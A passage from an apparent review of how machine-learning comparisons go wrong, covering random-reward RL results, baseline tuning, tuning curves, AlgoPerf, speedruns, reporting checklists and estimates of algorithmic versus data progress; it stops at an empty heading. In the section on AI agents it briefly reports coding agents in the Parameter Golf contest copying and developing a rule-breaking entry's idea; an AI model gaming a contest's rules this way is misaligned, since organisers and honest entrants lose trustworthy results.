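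Qwen often writes Python code to work through problems, although it can't run the code. Before training, about 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of answers without code. After training with random or wrong rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with and without code, a rise to 90% would have increased overall accuracy by 8.2 points, and a rise to 100% by 11.5 points. The increase in code use can therefore account for at most about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless accuracy also improved for each kind of answer.

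Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither account is a complete explanation. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach the model anything directly, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. In their view, random rewards harm a strong model less because most of the answers that get rewarded are correct anyway.

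*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests part of this argument with a well-controlled experiment. The researchers trained two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of main pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes still differed. The same number of correct answers were rewarded by luck in both runs, so that number alone can't explain the difference. What the model had learned earlier must matter, though the experiment does not separate memorised answers from real skill.

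*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The practical advice is less disputed. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one question.

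### Stronger baselines and gains that held

Recent papers also show that comparisons depend heavily on which version of GRPO serves as the baseline. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO got worse during training when rewards were rare, unless the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the policy that produced the data. They included the penalty in their baseline, which made the comparison less favorable to their own method. Other parts of the algorithm seem to matter less. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), learning only from correct answers or only from wrong ones gave about the same accuracy as full GRPO.

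*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a gain that disappeared against a stronger baseline. CARE, an addition to self-training, led by 4 to 6 points with REINFORCE and three seeds. With GRPO and five seeds, the model scored 20.4% with CARE and 20.7% without it. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.4 to 6.8 points, so CARE could still add the 4 to 6 points it first appeared to. The researchers also changed the algorithm and the number of seeds together, so the results don't show how much each change mattered.

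Some gains have held up better. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares a new method with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, on 14 benchmarks. The new method led by 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points with three training seeds, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain is 1.6 to 4.7 points. Three seeds were enough to distinguish the gain from zero because it was about five times its standard deviation across seeds. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new way of fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning. This method kept its advantage when DAPO replaced GRPO, and led by 18 points on logic puzzles.

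Changing the training problems can also bring large gains. Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, kept GRPO and generated new problems at the edge of what the model could solve. GRPO learns nothing from a problem when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, so a fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the model improves. In long runs on a dice task, their method reached 71.8%, compared with 33.3% for the baseline, and it also led on other tasks and across three model families. But these methods' developers ran the comparisons themselves, and no outside retest has yet confirmed the gains, as one did for DeepScaleR.

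## Protocols for fair comparison and reporting

Independent retests often come years after the original claim, when other researchers have already built on it. Authors could avoid much of that delay by making the first comparison fair. Proposals for doing so range from public contests to rules about what to retune, and differ widely in the resources they require and the evidence behind them.

### Deciding what to retune

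Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a chapter of its *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, sorts hyperparameters by their role in a particular experiment. The scientific hyperparameter is the one whose effect the researchers want to measure. Researchers must retune the nuisance hyperparameters for each value of the scientific one. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout, so the conclusion may not hold for other values. The playbook also counts the optimizer and the number of layers as hyperparameters.

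Suppose researchers want to know whether a network with eight hidden layers makes fewer errors than one with four. Depth is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because its best value generally depends on the architecture, and so is the strength of weight decay, which typically depends on model size. The researchers might fix the activation function, if they are willing to limit their conclusion to that function. They then run a separate search for each depth. In these invented results, each figure is the lowest validation error over five strengths of weight decay:

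| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 26.0% | 23.5% | 21.4% | 20.6% | 20.1% | 20.9% |
| Eight layers | 22.5% | 20.5% | 21.3% | failed | failed | failed |

With a shared learning rate of 0.001, the deeper network scores 3 points higher than the shallow one. When each network's rate is tuned separately but the search stops at 0.01, the deeper network's lead falls to 0.1 points. The shallow network's best result is at the edge of that range, which Google treats as a sign that the range is too narrow. Extending the search by two more rates puts the shallow network ahead by 0.4 points.

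The researchers should then retrain both winners with new seeds to see whether the 0.4-point difference could be due to chance. The search is also random, so another set of trials might have picked different settings. Google has found this variation to be larger than the variation between seeds in some cases and much smaller in others. The researchers should also check the loss curves and, if the deeper network is overfitting, add or retune regularisation before rejecting it.

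This comparison takes 60 runs before any repeats, and a third nuisance hyperparameter with five values would raise the total to 300. When the number of runs is limited, each added nuisance hyperparameter leaves all of them less well tuned, which can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Google therefore recommends fixing a hyperparameter when the caveat this adds to the conclusion is less of a problem than the extra runs needed to tune it. It advises against fixing learning rates and other optimizer settings, which tend to interact most with other changes. Hyperparameters with the same name may also need different search ranges. For example, good learning rates for Adam and for SGD with Nesterov momentum typically differ by several orders of magnitude.

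The playbook offers advice from experience and does not test whether teams that follow it reach more accurate conclusions. The retests of LoRA and of optimizers support its recommendations on learning rates and weight decay. Its standard for accepting a change suits engineers, who can adopt anything that seems to beat the baseline and is worth the added complexity, but a paper that names the cause of a gain needs stronger evidence.

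### What to hold equal

Researchers also have to decide how much tuning each method gets. Each way of making this equal favours some methods:

| Held equal | Tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Number of trials | methods with few hyperparameters or well-known good ranges, and methods with expensive runs |
| Search ranges | whichever method the ranges happen to suit |
| Time | methods with cheap runs and efficient software |

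In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a convolutional network at judging the sentiment of film reviews, and gave each model 50 trials. A logistic regression run took 1.56 seconds on a CPU, and a network run took 39 seconds on a GPU. The network therefore got 25 times as much computing time for the same number of trials, and on faster hardware.

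Giving each method its own search ranges is fairer than using the same ranges for both, but it can introduce bias. A researcher can make a method look easy to tune by searching only near a setting already known to work. To limit this bias, Teja S and colleagues estimated one set of search ranges for each optimizer and used it on all nine of their tasks. They found that Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice, even with a large tuning budget.

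Comparing methods at equal training time comes closest to comparing what a user pays for, but the result also depends on the quality of the software. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, Kasimbeg and colleagues found that dividing Muon's matrix calculations among the GPUs saved a lot of time in translation and ad-click prediction, but almost none in language modelling, where the optimizer's share of the work was already small.

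Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes a comparison fair, partly because nobody can measure how much past experience went into a popular model's search ranges. An unequal comparison can still be informative if the less-tuned method wins, because tuning it more would not reverse the result. For example, if a new language model tuned for only 20 trials beats the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned for 1,500, the result is strong evidence for the new model. If the new model loses, the difference may be due to the model, the tuning or both.

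### Tuning curves

A tuning curve avoids the choice of a single budget by showing the best validation score that a researcher can expect after one trial, two trials and so on. Dodge and colleagues calculate it from trials that the researchers have already run, so it needs no extra training. Sort the scores of *B* random trials from lowest to highest, *v*₁ to *v*_B. If someone draws *n* of these scores at random, the probability that none is higher than *v*ᵢ is (*i*/*B*)^*n*. The expected best score is therefore

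Σ *v*ᵢ × [ (*i*/*B*)^*n* − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)^*n* ]

For four trials that scored 70, 74, 78 and 82, the expected best of two is 78.5.

In the film review experiment, logistic regression did better with budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the convolutional network did better with larger ones. Dodge and colleagues also revisited a published finding that ELMo works better with fixed representations than with fine-tuned ones. The finding held for budgets between about 6 hours and a day, but fine-tuning was better with 10 days, and ordinary word embeddings beat both with under 2 hours. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, Dodge and colleagues needed 55 trials, or 18 days of GPU time, before the expected score matched the published one. The original BiDAF paper did not report how the model was tuned.

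Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula's estimates are too low on average, because it can count the same trial twice and a repeat cannot improve the best score. In the four-trial example, the average best of two different trials is 79.3, but the formula gives 78.5. In one case with 25 trials per model, this bias put the wrong network ahead. Tang and colleagues proposed a formula that excludes repeats.

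Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased formula varies more from one set of trials to the next. When *n* equals *B*, it returns the highest score observed, 82 in the example, which depends on a single run. In their test with 15 to 30 trials per model, the unbiased formula picked the worse model more often than the original formula did. Each side's example of a wrong ranking involves only one pair of models, so neither formula is clearly safer when trials are few.

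The small number of trials matters more than the choice of formula. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared an LSTM with a simpler network using two samples of 25 trials. Under both formulas, the LSTM eventually won with one sample and never won with the other. Bootstrapping, the usual way to estimate such uncertainty by resampling the data, fails here. Tang and colleagues found that its supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by the twentieth trial.

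Lourie and colleagues instead place upper and lower limits on *F*(*y*), the probability that one trial scores *y* or less. Raising both limits to the power *k* gives limits for the best of *k* trials, which they use to draw a band around the whole tuning curve. An 80% band contains the entire true curve in 80% of repeated experiments. They tentatively suggest calling the evidence weak if one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's curve, and strong if the bands do not overlap, in each case over a substantial part of the curve. With 48 trials of each model, they found strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor, DeBERTa, on MNLI.

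For the bands to have a useful upper limit over the first *k* trials at 80% confidence, researchers need about 6.25*k* trials, or 50 runs for a budget of 8. The best of 48 trials has an even chance of falling in the top 1.4% of all settings, but a sample of 48 contains on average fewer than one setting from that group, so the sample provides almost no information about how good those settings are.

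Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, get further by assuming a shape for the missing part. Near the best settings, they argue, the loss rises roughly like a bowl, with normally distributed noise from the random seeds. Leaving out the noise, the probability that a random setting has a loss of *y* or less is

*F*(*y*) = [ (*y* − α) / (β − α) ]^(γ/2)

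where α is the lowest achievable loss, β marks the upper end of the fitted curve and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. The exponent determines how hard a method is to tune. Halving the remaining distance to α takes 2^(γ/2) times as many trials, which is twice as many if γ is 2 but eight times as many if γ is 6.

Lourie and colleagues tested the formula with 1,024 runs each of a small language model, DeBERTaV3 and an image classifier. It closely fitted the best 34% to 57% of the scores. With only 48 trials, the older bands gave no useful upper limit after 8 trials, while the new ones extended beyond 48. However, the researchers choose by eye where the simple shape begins, and the search ranges must contain the best settings. The language model had only 33 million parameters, so the test does not show that the shape holds for large models.

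### How AlgoPerf charges for tuning

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) sets out separate AlgoPerf rulesets for methods that need tuning and methods that do not. Under external tuning, entrants submit a search space and the organisers count only the fastest setting on each task. Under self-tuning, an entry may adjust its own settings, but all the time it spends doing so counts towards its measured training time.

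*Accelerating Neural Network Training* reports that, for external tuning in the first competition, the organisers tried five settings per task and repeated this with five seeds, making 25 runs per task. They took the best time for each seed and scored the entry on the median of those five times, so slower settings did not count against the entrant. Self-tuning entries had one setting and three times the time limit. The winner never needed the extra time on tasks it completed, and the 2026 round cut the allowance to 1.5 times the limit.

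External tuning favours methods that improve a lot when a few settings can be tried in parallel, while self-tuning favours methods that work with the same settings on every task. The self-tuning winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, would have placed eighth under external tuning. The external tuning winner, a version of Shampoo, was about 24% faster than Schedule-Free AdamW on the seven tasks that both completed. Because the two entries used different optimizers as well as different tuning rules, this gap doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

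Neither ruleset counts tuning done before submission against an entry. For instance, the AdEMAMix entry that came twelfth in 2026 took its settings from a search of 100 configurations on the competition's nine tasks. To discourage entrants from fitting their methods too closely to its tasks, the first competition added altered versions of the tasks, for example with a different activation function. An entry that failed on an altered task lost its score on the original.

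The scores also depend heavily on the target. An entry that narrowly misses it gets no credit for that task, just like one that fails completely. When Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the scores with every target 12% easier, the best Muon entry rose from sixth place to first.

In their tuning curves, the ranking of optimizers also depends on the budget. DiLoCo, which wraps an outer momentum step around AdamW, had the highest expected score with up to five trials because only 1% of its configurations did very badly, compared with at least 70% for NAdamW, Muon and AdEMAMix. With more trials, NAdamW and Muon overtook it. DiLoCo's leaderboard entry came last, so although it was easy to tune, it was not fast enough to reach the targets.

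AlgoPerf is probably the most careful of these procedures, but it also requires the most compute. Scoring the first round took about 49,240 hours on eight-GPU machines, including roughly 3,469 hours for each external-tuning entry.

### Speedruns

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed score in the least time, and each can build on the code of the current record. If a new record changes one thing and uses the same hardware, the time saved measures the effect of that change on top of all the earlier ones. The baseline is also likely to be well tuned, because anyone who finds a weakness in it can easily set a new record by fixing it.

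The credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes were made, as in any sequence of changes. A change that helped early on may be useless after twenty later ones, and entrants have no reason to check unless removing it saves time. Kasimbeg and colleagues add that entrants may change the optimizer and the architecture together, which confounds their effects, and that such short runs may not show how an optimizer would perform in longer ones.

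OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, which had a related format, gave participants ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs to train the best language model that would fit, together with its training code, into 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks. One of the entries it praises combined at least two earlier improvements with a new weight decay setting, a different way of initializing the embeddings and other changes. Combining changes is a sensible way to win, but the resulting score does not show how much each one contributed. Other entries gained from methods used during testing, such as continuing to train on text that had already been scored.

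OpenAI reproduced every record before accepting it, which guards against mistakes and unrepeatable results. Selection still affects the records, because thousands of entries competed on the same test text and some choices may suit that text better than other text. Speedruns provide strong baselines and promising ideas with little compute, but a change needs a separate test at the model size and training length at which it will be used.

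### Checklists and refutations

Reporting rules cost far less than new experiments. NeurIPS introduced a machine learning reproducibility checklist in 2018 and required it for submissions the next year. It covers the range of hyperparameters that the authors considered and how they chose among them. Dodge and colleagues extended it with the number of trials and a tuning curve or similar measure. They then examined 50 random papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference, to see how many already reported such details:

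| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Best hyperparameters (at least some) | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Number of trials | 10% |
| Search ranges | 8% |

Readers could therefore usually learn which settings performed best, but seldom how many others had been tried. None of the papers reported everything on the list.

The survey covers papers that predate the requirement, so it can't show whether checklists help. The later audits of LoRA papers and of technical reports on open language models suggest that checklists have not solved the problem, although none applied to the many technical reports that never went through a conference. Checklists also govern disclosure more than experimental quality. The later NeurIPS paper checklist covers hyperparameters, error bars and computing resources, but it does not require equal tuning or an ablation. Authors who tried one setting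 for the baseline and fifty for their own method can comply by saying so, which still helps readers because they can then discount the result.

The "Refutations and Critiques" track proposed in 2025 could reward work that reviewers now undervalue, and it would require little from conferences beyond reviewing time. The closest precedent, the track for retests at the main conference on recommendation systems, is only mildly encouraging, because it gave critical findings an outlet but did not stop new papers from using weak baselines. A refutation track would also strengthen the incentive to overturn results, so it should accept retests that confirm the original claim.

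### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents could reduce the work of careful comparisons by writing the code and running the extra trials. The vast majority of Parameter Golf participants mentioned using coding agents, and OpenAI found that agents made it easier to set up experiments and test speculative ideas. Many submissions were small changes to leading entries. When an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and kept developing it. OpenAI built its own agent to flag suspicious entries for people to review.

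*Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) is a more encouraging example. Itin, the sole author, used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro to program, run and analyse experiments on optimizers that shorten their steps when momentum is high. The new optimizers at first seemed to help on an image classifier. Itin then compared them with ordinary optimizers whose effective learning rate matched theirs. Matching the rates removed most of the difference for a version of Adam and about half of the gain for a version of Muon. Five seeds were too few to tell whether the rest was real.

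One researcher with AI assistance could thus run controls that weakened the paper's headline gain. But Itin chose the research questions and checked the results, so the paper does not show that an agent would have planned those controls unprompted. Parameter Golf doesn't show this either, because it rewarded better scores rather than correct explanations.

### What a small laboratory can afford

The main objection to all these procedures is that only rich laboratories can follow them. Comparing two methods with 48 trials each takes 96 runs. At the size of Parameter Golf, those runs take 16 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. If each run took a week on that machine, the comparison would take almost two years. Strict rules could therefore push small teams out of the field or confine them to small models.

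Some of the remedies require little extra work. A team can report the number of trials and the search ranges without any extra training, and it can draw a tuning curve from random trials it has already run. A team that can run only ten trials per method can limit its claim to that tuning budget, which many of its readers may share. It can also use those trials to tune the learning rate, which Kasimbeg and colleagues consistently found to be one of the two most important hyperparameters across tasks and optimizers.

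Sponsors can pay for some of the larger comparisons. The AlgoPerf organisers ran the scoring for the first competition, and the cloud company Runpod gave $1 million of computing to Parameter Golf. Such support helps only with questions that fit an existing contest. Lourie and colleagues expect better statistics to save computing power overall, because fewer teams would build on false conclusions. That is plausible, but they do not measure the saving.

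The objection is strongest for methods that matter only in very large models, where even a rich laboratory may be able to afford only one full run. Controlled tests at several smaller sizes are then the best available evidence, though the gain may change with scale. A team that cannot afford even these smaller tests can still publish a better model, as long as it does not claim to know which change made it better.

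### Reading a paper's claim

These questions cover most of the errors that the retests found:

- What changed besides the part that gets the credit, and did the authors run the old method with all the other changes?
- Did they rerun the baseline or copy its score from an older paper?
- How many settings did they try for each method, and did each have its own learning rate?
- Is either method's best setting at the edge of the range they searched?
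- Is the gain larger than the variation between seeds, allowing for the number of methods and benchmarks they tried?
- Did they test at more than one model size, and did every run finish its learning-rate schedule?
- Has anyone outside the team repeated the comparison?

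## Estimates for the whole field: algorithms, data and computing power

Between 2012 and 2023, developers of language models used far more computing power, gathered more and better text, and changed their training methods. Because these changes happened together, their effects are confounded, and nobody can rerun the period with one cause held fixed. Researchers have tried to estimate how much each change contributed, either by fitting a statistical model to published results or by multiplying together gains measured in small experiments. Their estimates differ by orders of magnitude, partly because they measure different things.

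### A scaling law with a yearly bonus

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results for more than 400 models on three standard sets of text. About 230 of these came with the details they needed: the model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. They started from Hoffmann's scaling law, which gives the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

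loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

They then assumed that better methods have the same effect as extra parameters and extra text, and that this effect grows at a constant rate. For a model published *Y* years after the starting date, they replaced the number of parameters *N* with *N* × e^(*pY*) and the amount of text *D* with *D* × e^(*qY*). They fitted *p* and *q* together with the other constants. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so better methods increase effective compute at a rate of *p* + *q*. For example, if better methods doubled the effective amount of text every 10 months and the effective number of parameters every 30 months, effective compute would double every 7.5 months, because 1/10 + 1/30 = 1/7.5.

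Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the model. Across the versions that predicted best, the median doubling time was 7.5 months. The nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 such periods, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. In other words, a developer in 2023 needed 22,000 times less compute than one in 2014 for the same performance. (Gundlach and colleagues give the period as 2012 to 2023, but those are the dates of the dataset.)

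The single figure for the total gain is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, which over nine years implies a gain of anywhere from 28× to an absurd 10¹⁹× or so. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive and point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×.

Physical compute grew an estimated million-fold over the same period. Since the gains from compute and better methods multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. The gain from compute is 10^6 and the 22,000-fold gain from better methods is about 10^4.3, so compute gets 58% of the growth and better methods get 42%. A Shapley analysis of the improvement in loss gave compute a larger share, between 60% and 95%.

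Ho and colleagues' model can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text, since both reduce the amount of text a developer needs. It also assumes that a year's progress brings the same proportional gain at every scale. Versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted held-out results almost as well as the preferred version. The published evidence therefore doesn't rule out gains that depend on scale.

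### Laboratories choose how much to train

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) questions another assumption, that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Some are ahead, and they decide how much text and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests.

Suppose the laboratory with ten times as much text also has better methods, which make each token worth two. Its model performs as if it had 20 times as much text, but the fit includes only the tenfold difference, so it overestimates the effect of adding text. Datasets also grew over the years, so if the best-funded laboratories also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to larger datasets and underestimates algorithmic progress.

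The fit can also overstate progress if a laboratory with better methods releases the leading model after training it on less text than its rivals use. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and as 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

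Whitfill suspects that the estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent for text, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly trend divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. A gain of 3× a year is e^1.1, and dividing that exponent by nine reduces the gain to 13% a year. Over nine years, efficiency would then grow by a factor of about 3 instead of 22,000.

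Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and part of the gap in β probably has another cause. Ho and colleagues mostly left out the loss floor, *E*. A fall in loss from 4 to 3 is a 25% drop, but measured above a floor of 1.7 it is a 43% drop. A curve fitted without a floor therefore has a smaller exponent even if there is no selection. Leaving out the floor also shrinks the yearly trend, so the ratio between the two may hardly change, and Ho and colleagues found that including *E* made little practical difference to the doubling time. The objection is a reason to think the 22,000× could be badly wrong, but it isn't enough to determine by how much or even in which direction.

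### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues avoided these problems by measuring gains in controlled runs. In their small-scale ablations, all the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9×. They then took estimates from other papers of 2× for mixture-of-experts networks, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The product of all four figures is about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

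Their answer is that the gains grew with the size of the models. They extended their scaling curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got a total of 3,360×:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and text (Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's) | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other refinements, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |

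The first two rows together make up 88%. By this account, two changes produced most of a decade's progress in efficiency, and the many smaller refinements contributed little.

The division between those two rows assumes that developers followed Kaplan's law until 2022, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models it is unclear which rule the developers used. If developers had chosen good proportions all along, the 3.7× would move into the first row, but the product of the two rows would stay at about 1,300×.

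The long extrapolation from small models is a more serious weakness. With slightly different exponents, Gundlach and colleagues got totals as high as 35,860×, above the 22,000×, so the remaining 6.5× gap between the two studies needs no special explanation. Better datasets and tokenizers could also account for much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues left them out of the 3,360× because the estimates were too uncertain.

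Many commentaries quote larger figures from an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOPs. For example, a newsletter post by Anson Ho for the research group Epoch AI cites a total of more than 20,000×. MIT FutureTech's own summary of that version, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, refers to 2025 compute levels instead of 2023 levels.

If the reconstruction is roughly right, much of the progress that Ho and colleagues attributed to the passage of time came from growth in compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Byrnes (2026) imagines that the field switched to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing until 2025, but that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold because models became larger. A fit to the published results would show progress of about 39% a year, even though no algorithm improved in those seven years. A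 developer who kept training small models would have seen little of this progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOPs was only about 20×, less than the 32× hardware gain expected from a decade of Moore's law.

### The case for data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect progress from better data. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the progress came from data. Forecasters usually count any progress not explained by compute as algorithmic, which includes gains from better text. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics,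 code and questions like those in the benchmarks. Developers also buy such data from companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had revenue of around $1 billion.

Millidge admits to offering no detailed evidence. Qwen3 was also trained on more text than Llama 2, and companies' spending on data shows that they expect it to help but doesn't measure how much it does. Millidge therefore proposed training models with an old recipe and a new one, each on old and new data, using the same compute.

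In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined reduction.

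They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. (This is unrelated to the 88% in Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown.) But effects that add when measured in points don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives 44×, while the measured gain from both changes together was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Either the two kinds of progress overlap considerably or some of the estimates are inaccurate. The researchers tuned little besides the learning rate and warn that the figures for model recipes are less certain than their error bars suggest.

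The result also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than models trained on the 2019 text it was meant to improve on. This is probably due more to the tests, which cover ordinary English, than to the quality of the Pile. Newer collections use classifiers to choose text that raises benchmark scores, so some of the 12.0× gain may come from fitting the data to the tests.

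Data quality may also matter less in larger models. A small network has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb it and would have to repeat a heavily filtered collection many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite results from DataComp-LM at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs, where most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, although the claimed gain for the project's own new collection was 10×. Some changes to the model help mainly at large scale. Patel and Han argue that many were valuable mainly for keeping very large runs stable and affordable, which an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOPs can't measure.

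Anson Ho thinks that both data and scale-dependence are important but isn't sure that either fits the numbers. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the newer model's recipe about a million times more efficient. It is hard to believe that differences in architecture alone could account for that. Distillation could explain part of it. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, its teacher. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

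Byrnes tries this accounting on nanochat, a program for training small language models that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in October 2025. By early 2026 it could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware and 8× from better data. The hardware figure comes from a measured trend, but the others are guesses. The four factors multiply to 600, but so do many other combinations, so we can't use the total to check the guesses, just as we couldn't infer the causes of the four-point gain in the invented table from the gain alone.

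### What the yearly rates measure

Estimates of progress per year range from under 2× to 20×. Part of this range comes from differences in how performance was measured and which models were included.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a measure that covers many years, since most benchmarks become too easy soon after they appear. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model with ability *C* gets a score of

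σ( *a* × (*C* − *d*) )

on a benchmark of difficulty *d*. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%, and *a* determines how quickly it rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then related ability to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the ability gained from more compute with a fixed recipe, and *b* is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of *k* was 0.168, averaged over three families of Llama models that each used one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

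The estimate depends almost entirely on *k*. Values of *k* from the first two Llama families give rates of 5× and 4× a year. Llama 3.1 gives 20×, because extra compute seemed to help it less and the formula attributes the difference to better recipes. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho, Denain and colleagues also assume that *k* never changes, which rules out the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, and say they lack the data to test this assumption.

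Researchers can also pick a level of ability that a model has already reached, find later models that reach it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the required compute falls. Epoch AI's post lists a 2025 estimate of this kind by Aaron Scher, with a median of 16× a year. These rates can be extreme when they are based on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute, which works out to a reduction of 5¹² times a year, or more than 200 million. Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, because later developers can learn from the first model or train on its outputs.

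| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | compute for a given score on easy tests, in small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | compute for a given loss, relative to an LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3× | compute for a given loss in published models |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | about 6× | compute for a given ability across many benchmarks |
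| Scher | 16× | compute to match an ability already reached |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10× | all training, including reinforcement learning |

Gundlach and colleagues' annual rate averages the 3,360× gain over the eleven years from 2012. Over the nine years that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used, the same gain would be about 2.5× a year, closer to their 3×.

Estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher than those based on loss, as we would expect if developers have been choosing training text that resembles the benchmarks. Such text can raise scores a great deal without making the model much better at predicting ordinary text. Anson Ho's guess is higher than most partly because it covers training after pretraining, for which there is too little public data to establish a reliable trend. Ho's 80% interval is 2× to 50×, and Ho says the guess might change from day to day. It is also not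 an independent check on the 3× and 6× estimates, since Ho is the first author of both papers.

Some estimates may count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms and more efficient use of hardware together yield a gain of roughly 4× a year. Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips and sees them run at 40% of their capacity instead of 60%, because they spend more time exchanging data. Its engineers then get them back to 60%. Anyone who counts this repair as a 1.5× gain from algorithms, and also counts the new chips as extra compute without allowing for the drop to 40%, counts the same improvement twice.

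### Anthropic's own account

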